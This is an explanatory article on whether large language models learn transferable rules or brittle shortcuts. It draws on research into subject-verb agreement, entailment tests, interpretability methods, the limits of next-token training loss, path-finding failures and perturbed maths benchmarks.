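# Do large language models learn transferable constraints or brittle shortcuts, and how can the two be told apart?

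## What is the difference between a transferable constraint and a shortcut?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Such models write grammatical prose, answer questions and produce working software. Researchers disagree about what the models learn from this training. Some hold that the models learn general regularities, which combine with one another and carry over to inputs unlike the training text. Others hold that the models learn surface cues, which work on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones. Good performance on ordinary text does not show which view is right, because both general regularities and surface cues can produce it.

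English subject-verb agreement illustrates the difference. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. A model can find the subject and match the verb to it, or it can match the verb to the nearest noun. Here the nearest noun is "cabinet", which gives the wrong verb, "is". Linguists call an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor. Most sentences have none, so both methods usually give the same answer. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) trained a network on only the nouns from Wikipedia sentences, in their original order. The network still predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time.

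Suppose that matching a verb to its subject and matching it to the nearest noun give the same, correct verb in 95 of 100 sentences and different verbs in the other five. Subject matching scores 100%, while nearest-noun matching scores 95% overall and 0% on the five sentences where they differ. A model that matches the subject but errs at random on one sentence in twenty also scores about 95% overall, but it scores about 95% on sentences like those five as well. The overall score does not distinguish this model from nearest-noun matching, and averaging over more ordinary sentences does not help.

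A transferable constraint ("constraint" for short) is an internal regularity that tracks what makes an answer correct, so it keeps working when wording, topic or format changes. Subject matching is an example. A shortcut is an internal regularity that tracks a cue correlated with the correct answer in training, so it fails when that correlation breaks. Nearest-noun matching, for example, fails when an attractor appears. A heuristic is a partial rule that gives useful evidence on some inputs. Many heuristics together may cover a task widely or narrowly, so the term does not imply failure.

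*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, but fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from that data in some specified way. In the paper's toy example, a network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance when the shapes moved, so it had learned location. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller, but exposing that rule would require changing the shapes' size. A model that passes one out-of-distribution test may therefore fail another, so the claim that a regularity transfers is incomplete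 unless one specifies the kind of change.

### Early evidence of shortcuts

The best-known early cases come from image classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches, and a network that labelled a cat as an elephant because the picture gave it an elephant's skin texture. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, recalls a skin-lesion classifier that treated rulers as a sign of malignancy because malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them.

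The standard demonstration for language is HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. But a model using the word-overlap rule would also wrongly conclude that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge". In MNLI, the large entailment dataset on which McCoy and colleagues trained their models, 2,158 examples supported the overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it, so training did little to discourage the rule.

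The four models McCoy and colleagues tested, including Google's BERT, scored well on MNLI's own test questions. On HANS, they answered "entailment" almost every time. When that answer was wrong, they scored below 10% in most categories, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Yet other work had found BERT good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. The researchers concluded that BERT had the relevant grammatical information and failed largely because too few of MNLI's training examples required using it. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced the failures.

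These results come from older models, small by present standards, that researchers trained or adapted on labelled examples of a single task. They show that the failure can happen and how to look for it, but not whether current language models have it, and the history of research on agreement is a reason for caution. Linzen and colleagues tested LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. One trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder agreement cases, and they concluded that next-word prediction was not a sufficient training signal. Other researchers overturned this conclusion within two years. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) recounts that LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction reached high agreement accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

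Attractors still affect more recent models, though. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested a range of these models on sentences about slogans on posters. All of them favoured the verb that agreed with the subject, but after a singular subject, a plural attractor still made the wrong plural verb more probable by an estimated 2.4 bits (each bit is a doubling).

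### What happens inside a transformer

A model's behaviour doesn't directly show its strategy, so researchers also look at its computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens and turn each token into a long list of numbers. Pythia-70M, a small open model that researchers often study, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and represents each one with 512 numbers. Each token's list then passes through a stack of layers, six in Pythia-70M, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is called the token's residual stream.

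Each layer contains attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head compares the kind of information relevant to the current token (its query) with the kind available at the current and earlier tokens (their keys), and copies in content (values) from the best matches. MLP layers work on one token's stream at a time. They combine what is already there and, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add associated information stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed.

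Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trace how this machinery could produce agreement. After "The man I saw yesterday", the model must choose "is" or "are" at the position of "yesterday", but the information that the subject is singular is in the stream of "man". They hypothesize that an attention head at "yesterday" finds the subject and copies its number across, and that the layer then turns "singular noun" into "singular verb", which raises the scores of "is", "says" and "does". To test this, they altered the parts of the activations that carried number. Removing the plural signal from a plural subject made Pythia-70M produce singular verbs, and adding it to a singular subject had the opposite effect. Signals for "singular" had less influence, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the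 default. A nearest-noun shortcut could use the same components in the same order and differ only in which noun the head copies from.

Research on this question often uses probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, from a model's activations. If the probe predicts the property correctly on new sentences, the activations contain information about it, though the model may not use that information.

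An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces part of a model's activations on one input with those from another, for example by putting activations from "the key" into a run on "the keys". If the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, the replaced part plays a role in producing it. Both tools can mislead, and much of the argument over mechanisms is about how they do so.

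### Between memorising and a general rule

Transferable constraints and shortcuts are seldom neatly separated in real models. A model's rules can fall anywhere between a table of memorised answers and an algorithm that handles every case, depending on how many cases they cover.

Models learning subject-verb agreement pass through some of that middle ground during training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed ten training runs for each of several small Pythia models. At first the models favoured the more frequent verb form, "is" over "are", whatever the subject. Next they chose the verb form based on the preceding word. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects standing alone or followed by another plural noun, and dropped for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. After that, accuracy improved on all sentence types. The average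 across types rose slowly throughout and hid these reversals. Each stage had a wider reach than the one before. Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the last stage amounts to a rule of grammar or a heuristic that uses more of the context.

A trained model can also use several rules for the same task, some of which cover more cases than others. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to close one, two, three or four brackets at the end of a line of code, and scored each internal component separately. In CodeLlama-7b, which has 1,024 attention heads, 27 heads reached 70% accuracy on just one of the four bracket counts, six on two counts, and only one on all four. That head was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%, because less reliable components sometimes outweighed it. When Rai and colleagues amplified the reliable components,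 some models went from 0% to around 100% on the task. The prompts all followed one rigid template, so even the best head has been shown to generalize only across a narrow range of cases. Still, the question of whether CodeLlama has a constraint or a shortcut for brackets has no single answer, because its heads differ in how many cases they handle.

Memorising and generalising may even share parts of a model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorised noisy items in their training data and still solved the clean ones. It compared the circuits behind these two abilities, where a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of its performance on a task. The two circuits overlapped heavily, and the one for the general solution appeared to lie inside the one for the memorised items. Rote recall had built on the general computation, so removing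 one might damage the other. Since sophisticated and crude mechanisms coexist, Beckmann and Queloz sensibly suggest asking which ones handle a given task in a given model.

### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement about language models comes from treating three questions as one: how far behaviour transfers, whether a single internal mechanism handles all the cases, and whether that mechanism's parts recombine. These questions can have different answers. For example, matching each verb to the nearest noun is a single mechanism that handles every sentence, yet it transfers badly, and a patchwork of heuristics might transfer very well. Evidence on one question is therefore weak evidence on the others.

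Subject-verb agreement is hard to test with text alone, because a model may have seen "dogs" next to "are" thousands of times. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) avoids this problem by using two models that accept pictures as well as text. The study added a pair of invented nouns, one for a single imaginary creature and one for several. The captions were identical and neither noun had a plural "-s", so only the pictures showed which was plural. Training changed only the models' entries for those two words. Both models then chose the right verb more often than chance, even with three attractors (nouns of the opposite number) in the way, though they did worse than with real nouns and worse as attractors were added. Associations between particular nouns and verbs cannot explain this success, so some of what these models learned about number transfers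 to new words.

Findings differ on whether one mechanism handles all cases of agreement. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) found that a single direction in the activations of a late layer governs agreement in each of six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Reversing the activations along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Solinsky and Pakhomov, however, found several signals with different roles in Pythia-70M. One marked plural nouns for people in particular. Another helped produce plural verbs only when other words separated the subject and verb. A third followed the noun inside an embedded clause and played no part in agreement with the main subject. The two results would be compatible if several mechanisms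 detect whether the subject is singular or plural and pass that information to a common point late in the model. The cases would then share only the last step, and intervening there would not reveal how the model found the subject.

*Do the parts recombine?* A mechanism is compositional if it consists of reusable parts whose combination determines the result, so that it handles new combinations without new training. Studdiford and Misra provide modest evidence of this with invented nouns. The number mechanisms they identified before the models learned these nouns also worked on them. Schiffman studied a task with more steps. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model must notice which name repeats and then supply the other one. He located two small sets of directions, one at the repeated name and one at the final word, and found that the state of the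 first largely predicts how the second responds. Keeping only these directions preserved the right answers on new names and new sentence frames, and flipping either set reversed the answer. The parts therefore accept new contents, but these results cover a single task with the parts in a fixed order. Testing whether they can be rearranged would require a different task that uses the same name-tracking step for another purpose.

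## Does training to predict the next token determine what the model computes?

Nothing in a language model's pre-training, the first phase of its training, mentions subjects, verbs or grammatical number. The model receives passages of text and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights slightly so that the tokens that did come next become more probable. The quantity that this process reduces is the loss. For a text of tokens t₁ to tₙ, Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, gives it as

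loss = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to one token, given its prefix (all the tokens before it). Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The whole text has a probability of 1/64, the product of the three. With logarithms to base 2, the tokens add 1, 2 and 3 bits to the loss, for a total of 6 bits. A token's contribution rises from zero, when the model gave it a probability of 1, to very large values as that probability approaches 0.

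Averaged over many texts, the loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since most sentences could continue in several ways. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero when they match.

### Objective, interface and mechanism

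People use "next-token prediction" to mean three different things. The first is the training objective, which is to reduce the loss on predictions of the next token. The second is the interface through which a trained model produces text, in which the model outputs probabilities for the next token, a program picks a token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The third is a supposed mechanism, in which the model checks which word usually follows the last few.

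Generating text one token at a time puts little limit on what a model can write. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the probability of any text equals the product of its next-token probabilities, so a sufficiently powerful model could produce any kind of text this way, including text that needs careful planning. Errors can still accumulate. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86%. Bachmann and Nagarajan regard this as a failure to carry out a plan, which checking and backtracking might repair, so it doesn't show that the model never learned to plan.

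The phrase "next-token prediction" describes the mechanism poorly. A table of short word sequences could not predict ordinary English, because too many reasonable sequences are new. Williamson notes that Google found no instance of "tickled an echidna" when he was writing. The work needed to predict well also varies greatly between texts, even though the objective is the same. Williamson compares the opening of a children's algebra book about a monkey, where a reader can only guess at the missing word, with a proof from a geometry textbook, where a reader who knows some geometry and has seen the previous page can be almost certain of the missing symbol.

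Later training changes the objective, but the model still outputs one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a whole response, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The target is no longer the next token in human-written text. The term "next-token predictor" therefore accurately describes the model's output but only part of its training.

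Scott Alexander builds a broader argument on this distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He holds that the phrase "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of optimisation. At the outermost level, evolution designed the human brain, and companies design AI models. The brain or model then learns by making predictions. For the brain, he relies on predictive coding, the theory that it learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. This learning leaves behind some structure, which the person or model uses to solve problems. Evolution favoured whatever helped people reproduce, but someone doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can choose celibacy.

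Alexander's example from a real model is how Claude decides where to end a line. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction, but nobody could have worked out Claude's method from the loss. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that the model tracks the position in the line using helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating those curves.

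The argument shows that we cannot infer a crude mechanism from the training objective, but it does not show that the mechanism is sophisticated. Alexander adds that the structure inside a model probably looks like a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever the text describes. That claim needs its own evidence, because training to predict the next token could also produce a crude rule, such as making each verb agree with the nearest noun.

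### Prompts that the loss never scores

*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show precisely the gap between a model's training objective and its behaviour. Each training string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab", "aabb" or "aaabbb". Every string therefore obeys two rules. It has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The prefix "abaa" breaks the second rule, so no training string begins with it, but a trained model given this prefix will still produce some continuation. Adding "bb" would satisfy the equal-count rule by making three of each letter, while stopping immediately would break it by leaving three a's and one b.

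The loss does not depend on which of these the model does. Let p be the true distribution of strings and q the model's. The KL divergence between them is a sum over prefixes s:

KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) × [mismatch between p and q on the next token after s]

The loss weights each prefix by how often it occurs. For "abaa", p(s) is zero, so what the model predicts next doesn't affect the loss. One model might always add "bb" and another always stop. If they make the same predictions on every legal prefix, they have the same loss, and more training data of the same kind would not distinguish them. This is called underdetermination, or non-identifiability, meaning that different models fit the available evidence equally well.

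Reizinger and colleagues then trained a small transformer on all such strings of up to 256 symbols and tested it on prompts of eight symbols. Only five of the 256 possible prompts can begin a legal string. On the illegal ones, the model's completions followed the equal-count rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained model never followed it. The researchers also trained two versions with extra examples of illegal prompts, using completions that broke the equal-count rule in the "adversarial" version and completions that followed it in the "oracle" version.

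| Training | Validation loss | Illegal prompts on which the model kept the equal-count rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are only approximately equal, but the derivation shows that they need not differ at all. A more serious limitation is that the adversarial model needed special training to become so bad, so the experiment shows that such a model can have a good loss, but not whether ordinary training would ever produce one. Models trained in the ordinary way ended up well above zero, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to inductive biases, the tendencies of the architecture and training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

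In real text, almost any string has some small chance of occurring, so the exact tie becomes a near-tie. If a prefix occurs once in a billion texts and a model's loss on the continuation is 20 bits higher, its average loss rises by 0.00000002 bits. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For a simplified kind of training text, they take a predictor that has this ability and alter its answers only on prompts made of many examples. Because such prompts become exponentially rarer as they get longer, the altered predictor can be arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence and still answer those prompts wrongly.

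Two models that give the same output on every input may still work differently inside. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing what it computed. Further training did not favour the embedded solution, and accuracy on later tasks differed by 10%. A low loss therefore does not determine how a model behaves on all inputs, and knowing that behaviour would not be enough to identify its mechanism.

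When several solutions predict the training data about equally well, architecture is one of the things that affect which one a model learns. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry et al., 2024) compared five architectures on six artificial languages. In one language, every string starts with b and has an even number of a's. An LSTM, a transformer and Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, reached almost the same test loss on it (0.276, 0.277 and 0.274). On prompts that wrongly started with a, the LSTM still kept the even-number rule 86% of the time, Mamba 59% and the transformer 45%, where random output would score 50%. The models also differed on legal prompts, so similar losses did not mean similar behavior even within the training distribution. The transformer did best on languages with more complex rules, and no architecture was best overall.

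Mészáros and colleagues suggest that models extrapolate the simplest rules consistent with their training data. They found some support in the strings of a's and b's, where a transformer first learned a larger set of strings that obey the easier rule, then narrowed it to the legal ones. But which rule is simplest depends on the learner's input. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares learners given the whole chain of earlier reasoning with learners given only the current subproblem. With enough data, both do equally well in distribution, but they can differ out of distribution because having the whole chain may make a wrong rule easier to describe than the intended one.

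*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that nobody should expect a model to have learned to follow a rule from finitely many examples of its use. The paper starts from the philosopher Saul Kripke's puzzle about rules, which is that any finite list of sums fits addition but also fits endless other rules that give different answers for sums not on the list. The conclusion goes too far, because people also learn addition from finitely many sums. The puzzle shows that examples alone do not guarantee the rule, but it does not settle whether examples and inductive biases together will produce it.

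### Traces of the objective in later behaviour

The training objective can still explain a good deal about a model without determining its mechanism. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, also use an evolutionary comparison, but they draw a different lesson from Alexander's. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, so the upright human spine is prone to back pain. Similarly, a system trained for one problem may show characteristic weaknesses when people use it for another. The researchers predicted that language models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is probable text, even where probability has no bearing on correctness.

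"Embers of Autoregression" (McCoy et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 appears over 100 times more often in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". This wrong answer was fluent English, whereas occasional mistakes in shifting letters would have produced misspelled words.

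These models are now old, and the effects are smaller in at least one successor. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to reason in steps before answering. It did much better than the earlier models on rare tasks, scoring 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letters of words, against 100% for the usual first letters. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Differences between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the tasks were harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. On some rare tasks, it matched its accuracy on the common version only by generating many more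 reasoning tokens.

More recent results suggest that models are still sensitive to frequency in some cases. *CipherBank* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and other models on several classical ciphers and found many errors in decoding names. Names are hard to guess from the surrounding text, so these errors are consistent with sensitivity to frequency, though they are weaker evidence than a comparison between probable and improbable answers. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) compared grammatical judgements on sentences with common and with rare words. In one set of passive sentences, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. In sentences that test whether a pronoun matches the gender of its noun, it fell from 97.4% to 90.1%. In one set that tests verbs for causing something to happen, it hardly changed. According to the paper, these drops should not be treated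 as a pure loss of grammatical knowledge, since they also depend on which constructions a particular verb allows.

Such effects are weaker evidence about mechanism than they seem. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes the Embers argument as analysis at the computational level, which describes what problem a system solves but not how it solves it. A person decoding a smudged message also uses knowledge of likely sentences to fill in doubtful letters. A model might likewise apply the correct shift imprecisely and use probable text to settle the doubtful cases, or it might hardly apply the shift at all. In either case, it would score higher on probable answers. The cipher results therefore show that something besides the letter-shifting rule affects the output, but not whether the model has learned the rule.

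### When the correct answer teaches a shortcut

Training can also miss a solution with a lower loss. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, several paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and gives the start (the central node) and the goal (the end of one path). The model must write out the path from start to goal. The path is easy to find backwards, by starting at the goal and repeatedly finding the preceding node until reaching the centre.

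Standard training uses teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token of an answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens rather than its own output. For most of the path, the model can therefore find the next node by looking up the single connection that leads onward from the correct node before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat does not work for the first step out of the centre, where several connections lead onward and the model has to trace the path back from the goal to choose the right one. But once the model fits all the later nodes by looking up connections, those nodes no longer help it learn to trace a path, and the first step provides only a single right-or-wrong signal for a procedure with many parts.

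Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba on 200,000 examples until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models were about as accurate as choosing a path at random, which gives 20% with five paths. The test graphs came from the same distribution as the training graphs, so unfamiliar input does not explain the failure. When given a randomly chosen first node, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Even small models solved the task when trained on reversed paths, which confirms that the architecture could represent a solution. Replacing the visible answer with dummy tokens also let models solve the task, but only on some of the easier graphs.

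In this failure, the loss favours the correct solution, whereas with "abaa" several behaviours had the same loss. Guessing among five paths gives a loss of 2.3 bits on the first step, and solving the task gives a loss of zero, but training does not find the solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that similar failures happen with ordinary text. For instance, a model trained on novels might learn to write a resolution that follows from the earlier events without learning to plan those events to lead to it.

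Later work reproduced the failure and narrowed its cause. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), models again performed at chance on such graphs of various sizes. But *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept teacher forcing and changed the data, inserting a node from further along the path as a subgoal before the answer. Pretrained models then solved longer graphs that they had failed to solve with ordinary training. Other papers added to the training objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained small models to predict the order of later tokens as well as the next token. Of the training methods it tested, only this one reached perfect accuracy on graphs with five paths of length five. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also had models predict their own next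 internal state. Its results suggest, though not conclusively, that this helps models find solutions that generalise when training data are limited.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) provides the clearest evidence about the cheat itself. It used branching trees in which the earlier nodes of the answer do not reveal the next one. On these trees, ordinary next-token training began to produce planning, though training to predict several tokens at once still did better. The original result is therefore best read as a warning about one combination of objective and data format, not as evidence that next-token training cannot teach a model to plan.

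The objective may also affect which correct method a model learns. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained models on shortest-path problems with worked solutions, some efficient and some with unnecessary backtracking. The models learned the inefficient style more easily and predicted its next tokens with more confidence.

### When prediction recovers hidden structure

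The results so far concern what next-token training fails to guarantee. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a positive result, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They imagine that text comes from hidden concepts, such as a topic, a sentiment or, to return to agreement, whether the subject is plural. Each concept takes one of a limited number of values. If c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of values, x is the text so far, and f(x) is the list of numbers from which the model computes its final scores, then approximately

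f(x) = A · [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. In words, the model's last internal state is a weighted mixture of the log probabilities of the hidden concepts, given the text. After "The sheep", for example, the model should represent singular and plural subjects as both possible, while "The sheep are" should shift it strongly towards plural.

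The proof starts from the scores a language model gives to tokens. Each score is the product of f(x) and a list of numbers stored for that token, so the difference between two tokens' scores gives a linear equation in f(x). With enough sufficiently different tokens, these equations determine f(x) completely. If the model's predictions are also correct, these score differences must reflect how the hidden concepts make some tokens more likely than others, which connects f(x) to the concepts.

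The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The model must predict the true next-token probabilities, which requires enough data, a powerful enough architecture and successful training. The text, including the next token, must almost completely reveal the hidden concepts. Two further conditions limit how far individual tokens shift the probabilities of the concepts. The theorem also assumes that the earlier text affects the next token only through the concepts, so anything in that text that helps predict the next token, even a name that needs repeating, has to count as a concept. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theorem in simulations and in the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families, but these results cannot establish that real text satisfies the theorem's conditions.

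A linear transformation can also lose information. The conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the transformation invertible, which would make it possible to recover all the concept probabilities from the model's state. But in the theorem, A has one column for every combination of concept values and one row for every number in f(x). Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while Pythia-70M represents each token with 512 numbers. A matrix with those dimensions cannot be invertible, and different concept probabilities could produce the same internal state.

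The theorem is compatible with the failures above because its assumptions exclude them. It does not apply to "abaa", which has no true next-token probabilities to match, or to path-finding models that never learned to predict correctly. It also does not describe how a model computes f(x). It supports the view that good prediction requires tracking the hidden causes of text, but it does not show whether a model tracks them with a single rule or with many heuristics.

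### What the loss can and cannot decide

The training objective favors matching a verb to its subject over matching it to the nearest noun only if the two rules sometimes give different verbs in the training text. In the imaginary collection described earlier, nearest-noun matching gives the wrong verb in five of every 100 sentences. A model using that rule minimizes its loss by giving the verb form that matches the nearest noun a probability of 95%. Its average loss on the choice between singular and plural is then 0.29 bits per verb, compared with zero for perfect subject matching. Over billions of sentences, that difference creates strong pressure towards subject matching, provided training can find it. If one sentence in 1,000 is misleading, the difference falls to about 0.01 bits, and if none are, it disappears.

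A low training loss is good evidence that a model isn't using a mechanism that often mispredicts the training text, but it doesn't show which mechanism the model uses when the candidates differ only on text missing from the training data. Which of these the model learns depends on its architecture and training procedure. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found that, in models trained on artificial rules, it also depends on the diversity of the data.

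## How do models perform on problems unlike their training data?

Sentences with attractors are useful for testing agreement because matching the verb to the subject gives a different form from matching it to the nearest noun. Researchers have extended this method to arithmetic, practical advice and games. They usually take a task that models do well and change one feature. A model that has learned a transferable constraint should still do well after the change, while a model that relies on the shortcut being tested should not.

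| What changes | Example | What a failure might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | A school maths problem with a different child and different amounts | The model depends on details of problems it has seen |
| An irrelevant detail | A problem about counting kiwis mentions that five of them were small | The model uses every number it is given |
| A rule | Add 14 and 25 in base 9, where the answer is 40 | The model's procedure works only under the usual rule |
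| An unstated requirement | Should I walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? | The short distance outweighs the need to bring the car |
| The whole environment | A game without instructions, whose rules and goal the player must discover | The model needs to have seen similar tasks |

Each kind of failure could also have other causes, such as a misread prompt or weak arithmetic. The better experiments include comparisons that rule some of these out.

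### The same problem with a different surface

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only the four basic operations. Because it is public, models may have seen its test questions during training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, fell from 87% on the original questions to 79.1% on the new versions. The strongest models hardly changed, with GPT-4o going from 95% to 94.9% and o1-mini from 93% to 94.5%. Changing the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

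That conclusion was premature. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the original 25 models again. Fifty versions of one question are not fifty independent tests, because a hard question tends to stay hard when its numbers change. For each model, they therefore fitted the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = d_q + b × v

where d_q reflects how easy question q is for that model, and v is 0 for the original question and 1 for a new version. If new names and numbers hurt the model, b is negative. The effect was statistically significant in only eight of the 20 models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and when Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight.

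The other models may still have small drops, since 100 original questions are too few to reliably measure a difference of a few points. Most of the models did drop, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same questions and faced the same larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under the statistical assumptions some critics prefer.

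The eight models also seem to have failed for different reasons. Phi-2's drop vanished when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests it was weak at calculation. Gemma-2B's drop persisted when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt, but vanished when those examples began by listing the known quantities. The model may have failed to match each number to what it described. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only two models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

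Adding irrelevant details to problems in GSM-Symbolic caused much larger drops in accuracy, which the re-evaluation did not examine. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, which doesn't change the total of 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted them and answered 185. Such details lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 18% for Phi-3-mini, from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, the best of the models tested.

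The kiwi problem is a slightly unfair test, because nearly every number in a school problem matters, and people may also assume that the five kiwis do. o1-preview's mistake on another problem is harder to excuse. The task was to find what Liam should pay at current prices, and the problem included the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total was $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. A rule such as "a percentage next to a price means a discount" would produce this error. GPT-4o and o1-preview did well on problems with new numbers and much worse on problems with irrelevant ones, so a model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

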